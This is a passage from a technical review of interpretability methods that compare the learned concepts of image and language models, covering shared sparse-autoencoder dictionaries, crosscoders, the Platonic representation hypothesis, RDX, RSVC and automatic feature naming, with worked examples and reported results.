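where Aⱼ holds model j's embeddings, Dⱼ is its dictionary, and Zᵢ holds the scores from model i. A feature that helps to reconstruct all three models lowers this error more than one that helps only a single model. The training therefore favours shared features, as Thasarathan and colleagues point out.

They measured sharing in two ways. The first, firing entropy, shows whether a feature is active equally often in each model:

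FE = −(1 / log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here M is the number of models and pᵢ is the share of the feature's activations that come from model i. The result is 1 if the three models contribute equally and 0 if all the activations come from one model. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features had the maximum value of 1. A second group clustered around 0.6, close to the value of 0.63 for a feature that two models use equally and the third never uses.

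Three models could use a feature equally often but on different photographs, so the second measure, the co-fire proportion, is the share of a model's activations of a feature that occur where the feature is active in all three models. It was between 50% and 80% for about the first hundred features. Overall it was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the ViT and 27% for DINOv2, so most activations in each model were not shared by all three.

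Features that were active together more often also contributed more to the reconstructions, with a correlation of 0.63, or 0.89 among features with more than 1,000 joint activations. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. But part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because the study measured importance from a feature's average score, and a feature that is active more often tends to have both a higher average score and more joint activations.

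The jointly trained dictionaries only partly resembled those of autoencoders trained on one model at a time. After matching the directions one to one, Thasarathan and colleagues found a close counterpart for 38% of the features in the ViT, 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But two autoencoders trained on the same model can also learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this can happen even when the autoencoders behave alike. To attribute the difference to joint training, we would need to know how well two dictionaries trained separately on the same model match each other.

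### Shared scores and shared directions

Two models can share features in more than one sense. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, separate two properties that earlier work had often treated as one:

- **Translation:** the scores from one model, multiplied by the other model's dictionary, reconstruct the other model's embedding of the same picture.
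- **Concept consistency:** the two models' encoders give the same picture the same scores.

If reconstruction is perfect and no two lists of scores produce the same embedding, two models have equal scores exactly when model 1's scores reconstruct model 2's embedding. Equal scores reconstruct it because model 2's own scores do. Conversely, if model 1's scores reconstruct model 2's embedding, they must equal model 2's scores, because no other list produces that embedding. This second step fails for a sparse autoencoder, which has more directions than the embedding has numbers, so different lists of scores can produce the same embedding.

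Dhimoila and colleagues tested whether the link holds anyway, using the same three kinds of image model. Their evaluation scores combine reconstruction quality with tests of whether features learned from one model still work in another, and higher is better. The table includes crosscoders, which add up the outputs of all the models' encoders to get one list of feature activations.

| Training method | Translation | Concept consistency |
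|---|---|---|
| Each model reconstructs only itself | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| With a penalty for poor translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| With a penalty for inconsistent scores | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| With both penalties | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Universal Sparse Autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.435 |
| Crosscoder, scores from all models together | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, scores from one model alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |

Training for one property did not reliably produce the other. The crosscoder's consistency disappeared when scores were computed from each model separately. With the twelve bird and cat pictures, for example, adding the outputs of model A's encoder and model B's encoder can give a score for "blue background" that comes entirely from model A. The feature then appears active for both models, although model B's embeddings do not contain the background.

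The models also need some pictures in common. Concept consistency was zero when Dhimoila and colleagues matched only the overall distributions of scores and embeddings, without identifying which embeddings came from the same picture. It rose to 0.795 when they paired the embeddings for one picture in a hundred.

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) goes further by having the models share the directions themselves. A fixed random projection first maps every model's embeddings to 768 numbers. A single encoder for all the models then gives each embedding 6,144 scores, at most 32 of them above zero. A learned gate gⱼ between 0 and 1 splits feature j's score, sending the fraction gⱼ to a dictionary that all the models use and the rest to a dictionary private to that embedding's model. The reconstruction is the sum of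 the two parts. Training penalises errors in the full reconstruction, errors in the reconstruction from the shared part alone, differences between the models' shared scores, and gates that are not close to 0 or 1.

On the ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the full reconstruction explained 60% of the variance in the embeddings, the shared part alone 54%, and the private part alone 11%. With a fourth model of a different architecture, the shared part contributed slightly less than it did for another group of three, and the private part contributed more, as we would expect if larger groups of models have fewer features in common. The split also depends on the penalties, because one of them directly rewards reconstruction from the shared part. Zhu and Luo acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the strength of the gate penalty.

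Zhu and Luo report much better shared reconstruction than earlier methods, which explained 20% and 41% of the variance. However, the earlier methods had the harder task of reconstructing one model's embeddings from another model's scores, whereas Zhu and Luo's shared part starts from the model's own embeddings. Retrieval is a better test of whether the shared space matches pictures across models. With four models and 5,000 pictures, a search using one model's shared representation ranked the same picture from another model first in 3% of cases and in the top fifty in 21%. These rates are far above chance (0.02% and 1%), but the shared space is still much too coarse to identify most individual pictures.

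### How many features models share

The most detailed counts come from language models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with one to two billion parameters. The models divide text into different tokens, so the researchers first cut the text into pieces that match in all four. Each model's encoder scores the features for a piece of text. The scores are scaled and added across models, and the 128 features with the highest totals are used to reconstruct every model's representation of that piece. Without the scaling, Gemma supplied 93% of the total. In half of the training steps, the features are selected using only one randomly chosen model's scores, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available.

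The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for a separate autoencoder on each model. Ognev and colleagues then had each model select features separately on 100,000 pieces of text, and counted a feature as in use if a model selected it for at least 0.1% of them.

| Models that use the feature | Number of features |
|---|---|
| All four | 10,776 |
| Two or three | 1,650 |
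| One | 1,144 |
| None (below 0.1% in every model) | 19,190 |

About 79% of the features in use were common to all four models. Features that seemed specific to one model were much less stable. When the researchers increased the sample from 20,000 to 100,000 pieces of text, 92% of the features common to all four models stayed in that group, but only 22% of the one-model features stayed in theirs. Another 36% of the one-model features turned out to be shared, and 42% fell below the threshold. A count of model-specific features on a small sample will therefore consist mostly of rare features.

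Agreement was lower for a single piece of text, with all four models selecting about 59 of the same features out of 128. A reconstruction from those 59 explained 72.5% of the variance, compared with 74.6% for the same number of each model's own highest-scoring features. The shared features were therefore slightly less useful, so the text results support a link between universality and importance less strongly than the image model results do.

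*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar level of agreement. Its method translates several language models' embeddings into a common space and trains a single autoencoder there. For the same text, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features, and the overlap was the same for a model left out of the autoencoder's training.

### Sharing that the training creates

When a method trains models' encoders to choose the same features, their agreement is an expected result of the training. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their training directly improves two of their three measures of sharing: whether the models choose the same features, and whether the scores rise and fall together. It does not directly improve the third, which is whether the features mean the same thing in each model.

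Removing the part of the objective that reconstructs one model from another's scores reduced the share of variance explained in this way from 60% to 4%. The correlation between the models' scores fell less, from 0.87 to 0.70, and the number of a feature's top 50 texts shared by all four models fell from 20 to 10. Some of the remaining agreement may come from the models' embeddings, but the models still selected features together in half of the training steps.

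As a second check, Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, froze it, and then trained only a new encoder and set of directions for the fourth. The fourth model's reconstruction was about 98% as good as with its own autoencoder, and its scores correlated with the others' as strongly as if it had been included from the start. This is better evidence that the models share these features, although the new encoder still learned from features selected using the other three.

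The design of the autoencoder can also determine how many features look shared. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), standard crosscoders favour shared features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared several designs on pairs of embeddings from one language model, such as embeddings from two layers, and two of the designs never found a feature exclusive to one side. Conversely, *ChronoLens* (2026) notes that a penalty on the size of the scores can shrink a shared feature unevenly, so that it looks specific. As a control, it trains a null crosscoder with the same data and settings, and accepts a result only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the null one. A similar control for shared features would be to train a common dictionary on the embeddings of untrained models and count the features that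 look shared.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues hypothesize that models' representations are converging, which gives a reason to expect universality that doesn't depend on any dictionary. If they are right, models should share features even when one learns from pictures and another from text.

The original evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, the researchers found its 10 nearest neighbours in an image model and its caption's 10 nearest neighbours in a language model. They then measured the share of neighbours the two lists had in common. This share was larger for better language models.

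Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with larger collections. With DINOv2 and a language model, the overlap was 13.5% among 1,024 pictures and 0.8% among 15 million. In a small collection, two models can share a nearest neighbour because nothing more similar is available. In a large one, the image model's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. As the collection grew, the overlap between two models of the same modality stayed stable, as did the overlap between images and text when k was set to 1% of the collection's size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the items within them differently. We might therefore expect both kinds of model to have a feature for cars, but we have less reason to expect a shared feature for the angle of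 the photograph.

This also changes how we should read the finding by Gröger, Wen and Brbić that agreement about neighbours survives correction. Their correction shuffles one model's embeddings, so that pictures and captions no longer match, and recalculates the similarity many times. If τ is the level that shuffled data exceeds only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

(observed similarity − τ) / (1 − τ)

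or zero if this is negative. As Gröger and colleagues report, the correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to image models from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbours stayed near 0.85. Koepke and colleagues argue that ten neighbours out of 1,024 already reflect broad categories, so the surviving "local" agreement is coarse as well. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* draws the line elsewhere. It finds that models increasingly agree on which items are related, both nearby and across the whole dataset, but agree much less on the distances between them.

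Sparse features may agree across modalities better than the original embeddings do. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found that an item's neighbours usually matched better between models after sparse autoencoders had processed the embeddings, especially for models of different modalities. But the tests used samples of 1,000 items, so Koepke and colleagues' objection about small collections also applies.

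Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models' embeddings of 800 reasoning problems using centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity in overall geometry that runs from 0 to 1. Pairs of untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for pairs of trained models. Untrained models can't share learned concepts, so a high score on this measure is not evidence of universality. Usama and Chang attribute much of the similarity to architecture. The small number of problems probably contributed too, because Gröger and colleagues show that this kind of score is inflated when embeddings have many dimensions and the sample is small.

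### Whether shared features mean more to people

The ratings that Mahner and colleagues collected are still the best evidence that people can interpret shared features. The results from shared dictionaries are less encouraging. Ognev and colleagues used an automatic procedure to describe each feature and score how clearly the description fitted. Only 10.6% of the descriptions of shared features passed their threshold, compared with 4.1% to 10.2% for the features of separate autoencoders, so sharing a dictionary hardly made features easier to describe. The procedure may have written poor descriptions of good features. The descriptions that passed usually carried over to the other models.

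Features with similar descriptions can work differently. When Ognev and colleagues compared how strongly the same features affected the output of different models, the correlation was only 0.48. The number of shared features also overstates the number of shared concepts, because several features can represent one concept, as two did for the word "United".

Dhimoila and colleagues showed participants the pictures that most strongly activated a feature in one model and asked which of two other sets came from the matching feature in another model. The odds of a correct answer were 2.75 times as high for features with good alignment scores as for features from models trained without alignment. This supports the alignment score as a measure of whether two features match. The experiment didn't test whether people could name what either feature represents.

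Features unique to one model can also be meaningful. Thasarathan and colleagues found features specific to DINOv2 that respond to lines converging towards a vanishing point and to tilted views of a scene.

Shared features may also reflect shared data. The ViT was trained on ImageNet, which also guided the choice of DINOv2's training images, and Thasarathan and colleagues trained and tested their dictionary on ImageNet too. Given what Li and colleagues found about overlapping training data, some agreement between these two models is unsurprising.

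## Concepts that one model has and another lacks

Thasarathan and colleagues found that only DINOv2 has a feature for lines converging on a vanishing point. People can easily understand this feature, but a method that keeps only features found in several models would discard it. Researchers who study how models differ deliberately search for such features and treat each one as a reason to examine the data more closely.

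### Why differences are hard to see in one model at a time

Extracting concepts from each model separately and comparing the two lists often fails to reveal differences between similar models. The extraction methods return the patterns that account for most of an embedding space, and good models tend to share those patterns.

Suppose the animal had the larger effect in model A, so that the first number was 3 for birds and −3 for cats, and the second was 1 for blue backgrounds and −1 for green ones. K-means with two groups would then sort the twelve pictures by animal in both models, even though only model A represents the background.

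Kondapaneni and colleagues found the same problem with a small network trained to recognise handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. They compared an early version, which was 94% accurate, with the final version, which was 98% accurate. Non-negative matrix factorisation produced almost the same three concepts for both. The versions differed in the lower scores of untidy digits, but people usually inspect a concept by viewing only the highest-scoring images, which are the clearest examples and which both versions handle well. K-means had a similar problem, because the images nearest the centre of a cluster are also typical ones. A sparse autoencoder did give different concepts for the two versions, but they made the weaker version look better organised, probably because of random variation in the autoencoder's training.

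### Representational Difference Explanations, step by step

Representational Difference Explanations (RDX) compares the two spaces first and looks for groups afterwards. To find groups that exist in model A but not in model B, it works as follows:

1. Embed the same items with both models. For each item, rank all the others by distance in each space. Ranks are comparable between models even if one model's numbers are much larger.
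2. For each pair of items i and j, compute

   G = tanh( γ (a − b) / min(a, b) )

   where a and b are the ranks of j among i's neighbours in models A and B, and γ is a constant. G is negative if the two items are closer in model A.
3. Convert G into an affinity, F = exp(−βG), where β is another constant. The affinity is above 1 for pairs that are closer in model A, and near 1 for pairs that the models treat alike. Average it with the affinity for the same pair in the opposite order.
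4. Apply spectral clustering, which divides the items into groups of similar size while cutting as little affinity as possible. Ask for one group more than needed and discard the one with the lowest average affinity.
5. In each remaining group, find the image with the highest total affinity to its nearest neighbours in the group. Show it with those neighbours in a grid of nine.

Swapping the models gives the groups that exist only in model B.

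The division in step 2 gives more weight to changes among near neighbours. With γ = 0.1, G is about −1 for an item that moves from rank 1 to rank 101, but only −0.02 for one that moves from rank 500 to rank 600.

We can apply this to the changed model A and the original model B, using γ = 0.1 and β = 5 and giving tied pictures their average rank. For a bird on blue whose second number in model B is 0, the other two birds on blue each have rank 1.5 in model A and 3.5 in model B, so the affinity of each, measured from this picture, is 1.94. The bird on green at the same point in model B has rank 1 there but rank 4 in model A, so its affinity is 0.23. Spectral clustering with these affinities splits the pictures into two groups by background, which k-means had failed to do.

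### Tests with known differences

On the handwritten digits, RDX found styles of 3, 5 and 8 that the early version mixed together and the final version kept apart. In the other direction, it found difficult 3s and 5s that only the final version grouped correctly, but no group of 8s. Linear classifiers trained on the two versions agreed more often on 8s (98%) than on 3s or 5s (95%), so the absence of 8s was probably correct.

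Kondapaneni and colleagues then trained a network with every 9 relabelled as a 4, which should make it mix the two digits. When they compared it with a normal network, RDX's groups showed the mixing. K-means and non-negative matrix factorisation each produced six groups, only one of which related to the change. The researchers also trained two networks on upright and upside-down digits. The first had the same labels for both orientations, while the second had new labels for the upside-down digits. RDX showed that only the first network mixed upright and upside-down 6s, 7s and 9s.

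A third test used photographs of birds, each described by a network's scores for 112 human-defined attributes. The researchers deleted one attribute, such as "spotted wing", and compared the descriptions with and without it. RDX's groups from the incomplete descriptions mixed birds with and without spotted wings, while its groups from the complete ones contained mostly birds with spotted wings. A version of non-negative matrix factorisation gave the same groups for both, such as yellow birds and seabirds, which were unrelated to spotted wings.

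The researchers scored each method by counting the pairs of pictures in a grid that were closer together in the model the grid came from than in the other model. RDX scored best throughout, but this was almost guaranteed because it chooses pictures by nearly the same rule. Kondapaneni and colleagues also point out that two methods can have equal scores while only one of them focuses on the known difference. The experiments with deliberate changes are therefore better evidence.

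### Unknown differences

RDX has also found unplanned differences between models. In a comparison of DINOv2 with its predecessor, DINO, on photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys, DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons and for gibbons with white cheeks. DINO's groups seemed to follow the setting, and included siamangs lying in grass, assorted primates behind fences, and blurry pictures taken through glass.

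RDX compared CLIP with a version of CLIP that had extra training on iNaturalist, a website where people share and identify photographs of wild species. For maple trees, it produced five grids of nine photographs for each model. In the grids from the iNaturalist version, 43 of the 45 photographs belonged to the most common species in their grid, compared with 25 of 45 in the grids from CLIP. The extra training used species labels, so this difference was expected, but RDX found it without using the labels. One grid showed young, bushy maples near rocks and water, most of them silver maples. A linear classifier on the iNaturalist version identified eight of these nine photographs correctly, and one on CLIP identified four.

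Models that grouped images differently sometimes classified them with similar accuracy. On the primates, linear classifiers reached 91.8% with DINO and 92.1% with DINOv2. On crows and ravens, CLIP scored 79.0% and the iNaturalist version 78.7%, even though RDX found groups unique to each, such as footprints in CLIP.

*Representational Difference Distillation* (Mugisha and Irakiza, 2026) uses the original code to reproduce the comparison of handwritten digits, then uses RDX to train a small network to imitate a larger one. At regular intervals, RDX identified pairs of pictures that only one of the networks placed close together, and the training concentrated on those pairs. The small network reached 75.58% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 75.45% for an existing method that gives all pictures equal weight. Each figure comes from a single run, so training on the differences that RDX found showed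 no clear advantage.

RDX compares every pair of items, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of items. Kondapaneni and colleagues applied it to at most 5,000 images. RDX also splits a gradual concept such as roundness into separate groups, just as sparse autoencoders split curved concepts.

### Predicting one model's concepts from another

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, introduced an earlier method, RSVC, that starts from one model's concepts and measures whether the other model contains the same information. It considers one class at a time:

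1. Collect the photographs that either model assigns to the class, and cut them into patches.
2. Factorise each model's embeddings of the patches into ten concepts. Every patch then has a score for each concept.
3. Train a linear regression to predict the scores for model 1's concepts from model 2's embeddings. A penalty encourages it to use few of model 2's numbers.
4. For each concept, calculate the correlation between the predicted scores and the real ones. A correlation near zero means that a linear regression can't recover the concept from model 2.

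Viewing only the patches with the highest scores could again hide the difference, because the regression fits those scores most closely. RSVC therefore also shows the patches whose scores the regression greatly underestimated and those whose scores it greatly overestimated.

The researchers tested this with a planted concept. They trained two networks on photographs of birds and added a small pink square to some of the photographs. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of one species, the common eider, and on no others. For the second, it appeared on half of the photographs of every species, so it gave no information about the species. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy on the test photographs. The first network had a concept for the pink square. The regression from the second network's embeddings predicted that concept's scores with a correlation of about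 zero, but the correlation was high for other concepts.

In comparisons of standard image models, the correlation was above 0.6 for most concepts. One exception came from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which had a concept for hands lifting barbells. The regression from a small vision transformer's embeddings gave scores that were too high for weight plates and too low for people beside gym equipment. These embeddings seem to represent the gym without distinguishing the act of lifting.

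A concept that model 2 lacks could have little effect on model 1's decisions. To check this, the researchers replaced model 1's scores for one concept with scores predicted from model 2. They then rebuilt model 1's embeddings, passed them to its classifier, and recorded how much the answers changed. As a control, they did the same with scores predicted from model 1's own embeddings, because any regression makes some errors.

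The rebuilt embeddings moved further from the control as the correlation fell. The classifier's answers changed only when the concept was also important, as judged by a separate measure of how much each concept contributes to a decision. Concepts with medium correlation and medium importance accounted for most of the differences in behaviour. The few concepts with low correlation and high importance are the best candidates for concepts that one model learned and the other did not.

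### Predicting where models will disagree

RDX and RSVC need both models' embeddings of every item. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether one model's embedding of a picture is enough to predict how much other models will disagree about it.

For each picture, they found its 50 nearest neighbours among ImageNet's training photographs in a main model and in several comparison models. The agreement for the picture is

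NA = average over comparison models of (neighbours shared with the main model) / 50

They then trained a small network to predict NA from the main model's embedding alone. The correlation between predicted and measured agreement was between 0.71 and 0.75 when the main model was CLIP, DINOv2 or a vision transformer trained on labelled pictures, so the predictor accounted for roughly half of the variation in agreement across pictures. The correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.77 with other combinations of six models.

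The prediction was worse on unfamiliar images. On nine other datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.41 for satellite images to 0.66 for aircraft. Adding heavy random noise to the images reduced the correlation from 0.73 to 0.39. CLIP's embeddings also predicted agreement partly because CLIP's own neighbours were used to measure it. When Ma and colleagues used CLIP's embeddings to predict agreement among three other models, the correlation was 0.58.

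Whether two models disagree therefore depends on the picture, but this doesn't show that each disagreement reflects a difference in concepts. A picture of a common dog breed may have hundreds of near-identical neighbours, so two models could pick different sets of 50 of them without representing the dog differently, and a predictor could learn to recognise such crowded regions. Predicted disagreement was also only weakly correlated with classification errors (average rank correlation 0.21). It could still be useful for choosing which few thousand pictures in a large collection to run RDX on.

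### Describing differences in plain language

A grid of pictures leaves the user to work out what the pictures have in common. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline that writes the description and then tests it. It compares the text that an original language model and a changed version produce, not their embeddings:

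1. Sort a collection of prompts into groups on similar topics, and have both models answer every prompt.
2. Give a third language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group, and ask it to describe how the two models differ. This description is a hypothesis.
3. Give another language model the hypothesis and a single new answer, without revealing which model wrote it. Ask for a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits each side of the description.
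4. Use a statistical test to check whether the scores separate the two models' answers. Adjust for the number of hypotheses, so that about 5% of the accepted ones at most should be false discoveries.

To test the pipeline, the researchers gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona, and did this for 36 personas. They searched for each persona using prompts written for the other 35. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis described the right persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a hypothesis. These personas changed the answers strongly, so the differences were easier to find than in the real cases that followed.

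The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses for three real changes and three collections of prompts.

| Change to the model | Statements about personality and values (135 hypotheses) | Openings of biographical and other factual texts (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
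| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The model with ten edited facts often drifted into writing about Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. One of the edits concerned Tirana, Albania's capital, so its effects had probably spread beyond the intended fact. A conventional test of the same model, using single-word yes or no answers, had shown almost no change. The model without Harry Potter more often left factual texts unfinished or filled them with errors. The pipeline accepted no hypotheses about that model's personality and values, which shows that it doesn't always find something.

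An accepted hypothesis helps another model tell the two sets of answers apart, but Pope and colleagues warn that some of its clauses may be wrong. Hypotheses also tend to combine several differences in tone and content, since a longer list of clues makes the answers easier to separate. The pipeline can find only differences that the chosen prompts bring out.

### Four causes of a difference

A group that appears in only one model may reflect a real concept, but it can also come from noise, a shortcut, or a mismatch of scale or geometry. The tests below give different results depending on the cause.

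| Test | Real concept | Shortcut | Noise | Scale or geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the models from new random starting points | Difference remains | Difference remains | Difference mostly disappears | Difference usually remains |
| Fit a linear map between the spaces and compare new items | Difference remains | Difference remains | Difference may remain | Difference disappears |
| Use items on which the pattern no longer goes with the class | Model stays accurate | Model loses accuracy | Little effect | Little effect |

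Image models that differ only in their random seed can develop distinct internal representations, as Mahner and colleagues note. A comparison of two models therefore needs a baseline from two copies of the same model trained with different seeds. Kondapaneni and colleagues used one seed for all the networks in RDX's digit tests, so the tests can't show how many differences RDX would find between two such copies. RDX also returns as many groups as the user asks for, whether or not the models really differ.

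The search for concepts can also introduce noise. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used a shared dictionary to compare two language models, Llama and Qwen, and found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. That feature appeared in all five training runs of the dictionary, but features for narrower political narratives appeared in only two or three. Shuffling the items, as in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shows how much agreement to expect from unrelated models. Identifying concepts that one model lacks requires a different baseline, which is how much equivalent models disagree.

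The original and changed versions of model A contain the same information, since multiplying the first number by three and dividing the second by three turns one into the other. But RDX would report a difference between them, because the nearest pictures outside a picture's own group share its background in the original and its animal in the changed version.

RDX can optionally start by learning a linear map that makes one space as similar as possible to the other, using 70% of the items and checking the result on the rest. In the comparison of maples, a group of trees in autumn colours disappeared after this step. Both models could represent the group, but only one gave it much weight. RSVC's regression has a similar effect because it can stretch or shrink any direction. Ranking distances corrects for differences in overall scale but not for a stretched direction. Comparing raw distances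 would be worse, because models agree little on them in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*.

The penalty on scores that can make a shared feature look specific to one model also belongs here, because it turns a difference of scale into a false difference of concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested for this in a comparison of an original language model and its chat-trained version. They found the multiple β of each feature that best fits each model's embeddings, then calculated

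ν = β(original) / β(chat)

A value near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means both models have it equally. Many of the 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model failed this kind of test. A dictionary that keeps a fixed number of the highest scores instead of using the penalty largely avoided this problem.

A concept can still look unique to one model after a linear map between the two, yet be present in both. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* points out that its political feature shows only that Llama has no single direction with the same function, so Llama may still have the concept. Most of the features the paper found in only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

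**Shortcuts.** The pink square passed all of RSVC's checks because the first network used it to recognise eiders and the second network didn't contain it. RSVC's replacement test shows that a difference affects decisions, but shortcuts affect decisions just as sound concepts do. To tell them apart, we need items that break the usual link, such as eiders without the square and other birds with it. The adversarial splits that Atanov and colleagues built from discovered labellings do this systematically. The groups that DINO formed around fences and grass may also be shortcuts. DINO and DINOv2 were almost equally accurate on the primates, but if each species usually appears in the same surroundings, DINO could have relied on those. Photographs of siamangs behind fences and spider monkeys on grass would be a better test.

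### What a filter for agreement would do with these groups

A method that kept only groupings supported by both models would reject the hands lifting barbells and the spotted wings. It would probably also rank the species of maple below some grouping that CLIP supports more strongly, such as leaf colour. People, or at least experts, recognise all of these concepts. The method would also correctly reject the pink square, but it can't distinguish that case from the others because it discards candidates regardless of why the models disagree.

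A search for differences has the opposite weakness, because it returns the square and the barbells together. Someone then has to retrain models, fit maps and collect unusual pictures to tell them apart. The filter takes less work and suits labelling a dataset with familiar categories, because any strong model is likely to have most of them. If one model has had specialist training on the dataset, the candidates that the filter rejects may be more interesting than those it keeps. A researcher could save the rejected candidates and run the tests on those that most affect that model's decisions.

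## Testing whether a discovered concept means something to people

Searching for agreement or for differences between models gives us a list of candidates, but we still have to find out what each one is. Calling a candidate a concept can mean that it matches a label people already use, that someone can write a fluent name for it, that people can recognise it in new items, or that the model uses it. These claims need different tests, and a candidate can pass one and fail another.

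| Claim | Test | Example that passes this test but fails the next one |
|---|---|---|
| It matches a known label | Compare it with labels that people assigned | In Waterbirds, a feature for water matches the label "waterbird" on 95% of the photographs, but "waterbird" is the wrong name for it |
| Someone can write a name that fits it | Predict new items from the name alone | "Written by a man" fits a grouping of blog posts that a language model recovered with 80% accuracy, but people reached only 60% |
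| People can recognise and apply it | Have people sort new items | People can see some concepts in photographs that hardly affect a classifier's answers |
| The model uses it | Change the concept inside the model and see whether the output changes | |

A model can also use something that people cannot recognise. The green pixel labelling can be described exactly in one sentence, but nobody could use it to sort photographs by eye.

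### Known labels cannot validate a new concept

Clustering accuracy evaluates a whole grouping. For a sparse autoencoder, researchers can instead look for the feature that best predicts each label, as Cornet and colleagues did. The autoencoder has thousands of features, so some will match a label only because they respond to something that usually accompanies it, such as the water behind a waterbird.

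Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, test features with pairs of artificial images that differ in one attribute. If a feature detects red beaks, its score should change when only the beak's colour changes. They tested autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings and found that moderate dictionary sizes worked best, while larger ones could make the features respond less reliably to such changes.

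These tests need labels, so a candidate that nobody has labelled can score badly even if it is meaningful. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) gives an example from SeLa, a method that sorts photographs into groups while it learns to embed them. SeLa put indoor volleyball and beach volleyball in separate groups. ImageNet has one label for both, so clustering accuracy would count at least one of the groups as a mistake.

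Laina and colleagues also compared SeLa's groups with k-means clusters of MoCo embeddings. The two groupings scored 44.0 with each other on a measure of shared information, but 40.7 and 37.3 with ImageNet's classes. The models may therefore share some structure that the labels lack, although part of the difference could be because both groupings had 3,000 groups and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that scoring automatically generated explanations by how well they match researchers' earlier explanations can be systematically misleading. It proposes checking whether the parts of a model that an explanation groups together can be swapped without changing the model's behaviour.

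### How a language model names a candidate

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have language models name them. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, studied a typical procedure for pictures:

1. Select some pictures on which the feature has a high score and some on which it has a low score.
2. Show both sets to a language model that accepts pictures, and ask for a short description of what distinguishes them.
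3. Give a language model the description and a new set of pictures, and ask which pictures it applies to.
4. Compare the answers with the feature's actual scores on those pictures.

The result is an F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of active pictures that the model found. Half of the test pictures were active, so a score of 50% corresponds to guessing.

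Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features scored between about 60% and 71% with reasonable settings, depending on the dataset. Showing 24 pictures instead of one raised the score from 48.2% to 60.9% on computer-generated faces and from 63.4% to 69.7% on satellite images. Other choices helped on one dataset and hurt on another. Pictures with very high feature scores worked best for faces, but for tissue slides, using only the most extreme pictures gave 63.6%, compared with 69.9% for a wider range. One feature for pale staining, for example, had its highest scores on empty slides.

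Meissen and colleagues also generated artificial pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept. Compared with using random low-scoring pictures, this raised the score for faces from 65.9% to 67.2% but lowered it for tissue slides from 68.4% to 60.5%. Removing a hat from a picture of a face is easy, but it's unclear what the opposite of "open water" would look like.

To check the procedure, they applied it to facial attributes that already had labels. The automatic descriptions scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the true labels. The procedure can therefore describe a clear concept well, and the lower scores for the autoencoder's features suggest that many of those features do not match such a clear concept. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 both wrote and judged the descriptions, so a good score means that a language model can apply the description. Testing whether people can apply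 it requires a separate experiment.

Language models may be better at this task than people. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 16 users and a language model described two features of an image model and predicted how active they would be on other pictures. The language model did better overall, although 7 users were better than it at recognising pictures on which the feature was inactive. Most users correctly identified the features as "branches" and "water" but still found it hard to predict their activity. This comparison covered only two features, which is too few to generalise from.

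### Plausible names for meaningless patterns

The main risk of automatic naming is that a language model will write a convincing name for a meaningless pattern. People make the same mistake. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues took the sentences that scored highest on various directions in BERT's last layer and asked annotators to look for a common pattern.

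| Source of the sentences | Number of sets | Sets in which annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own coordinates | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Sentences chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

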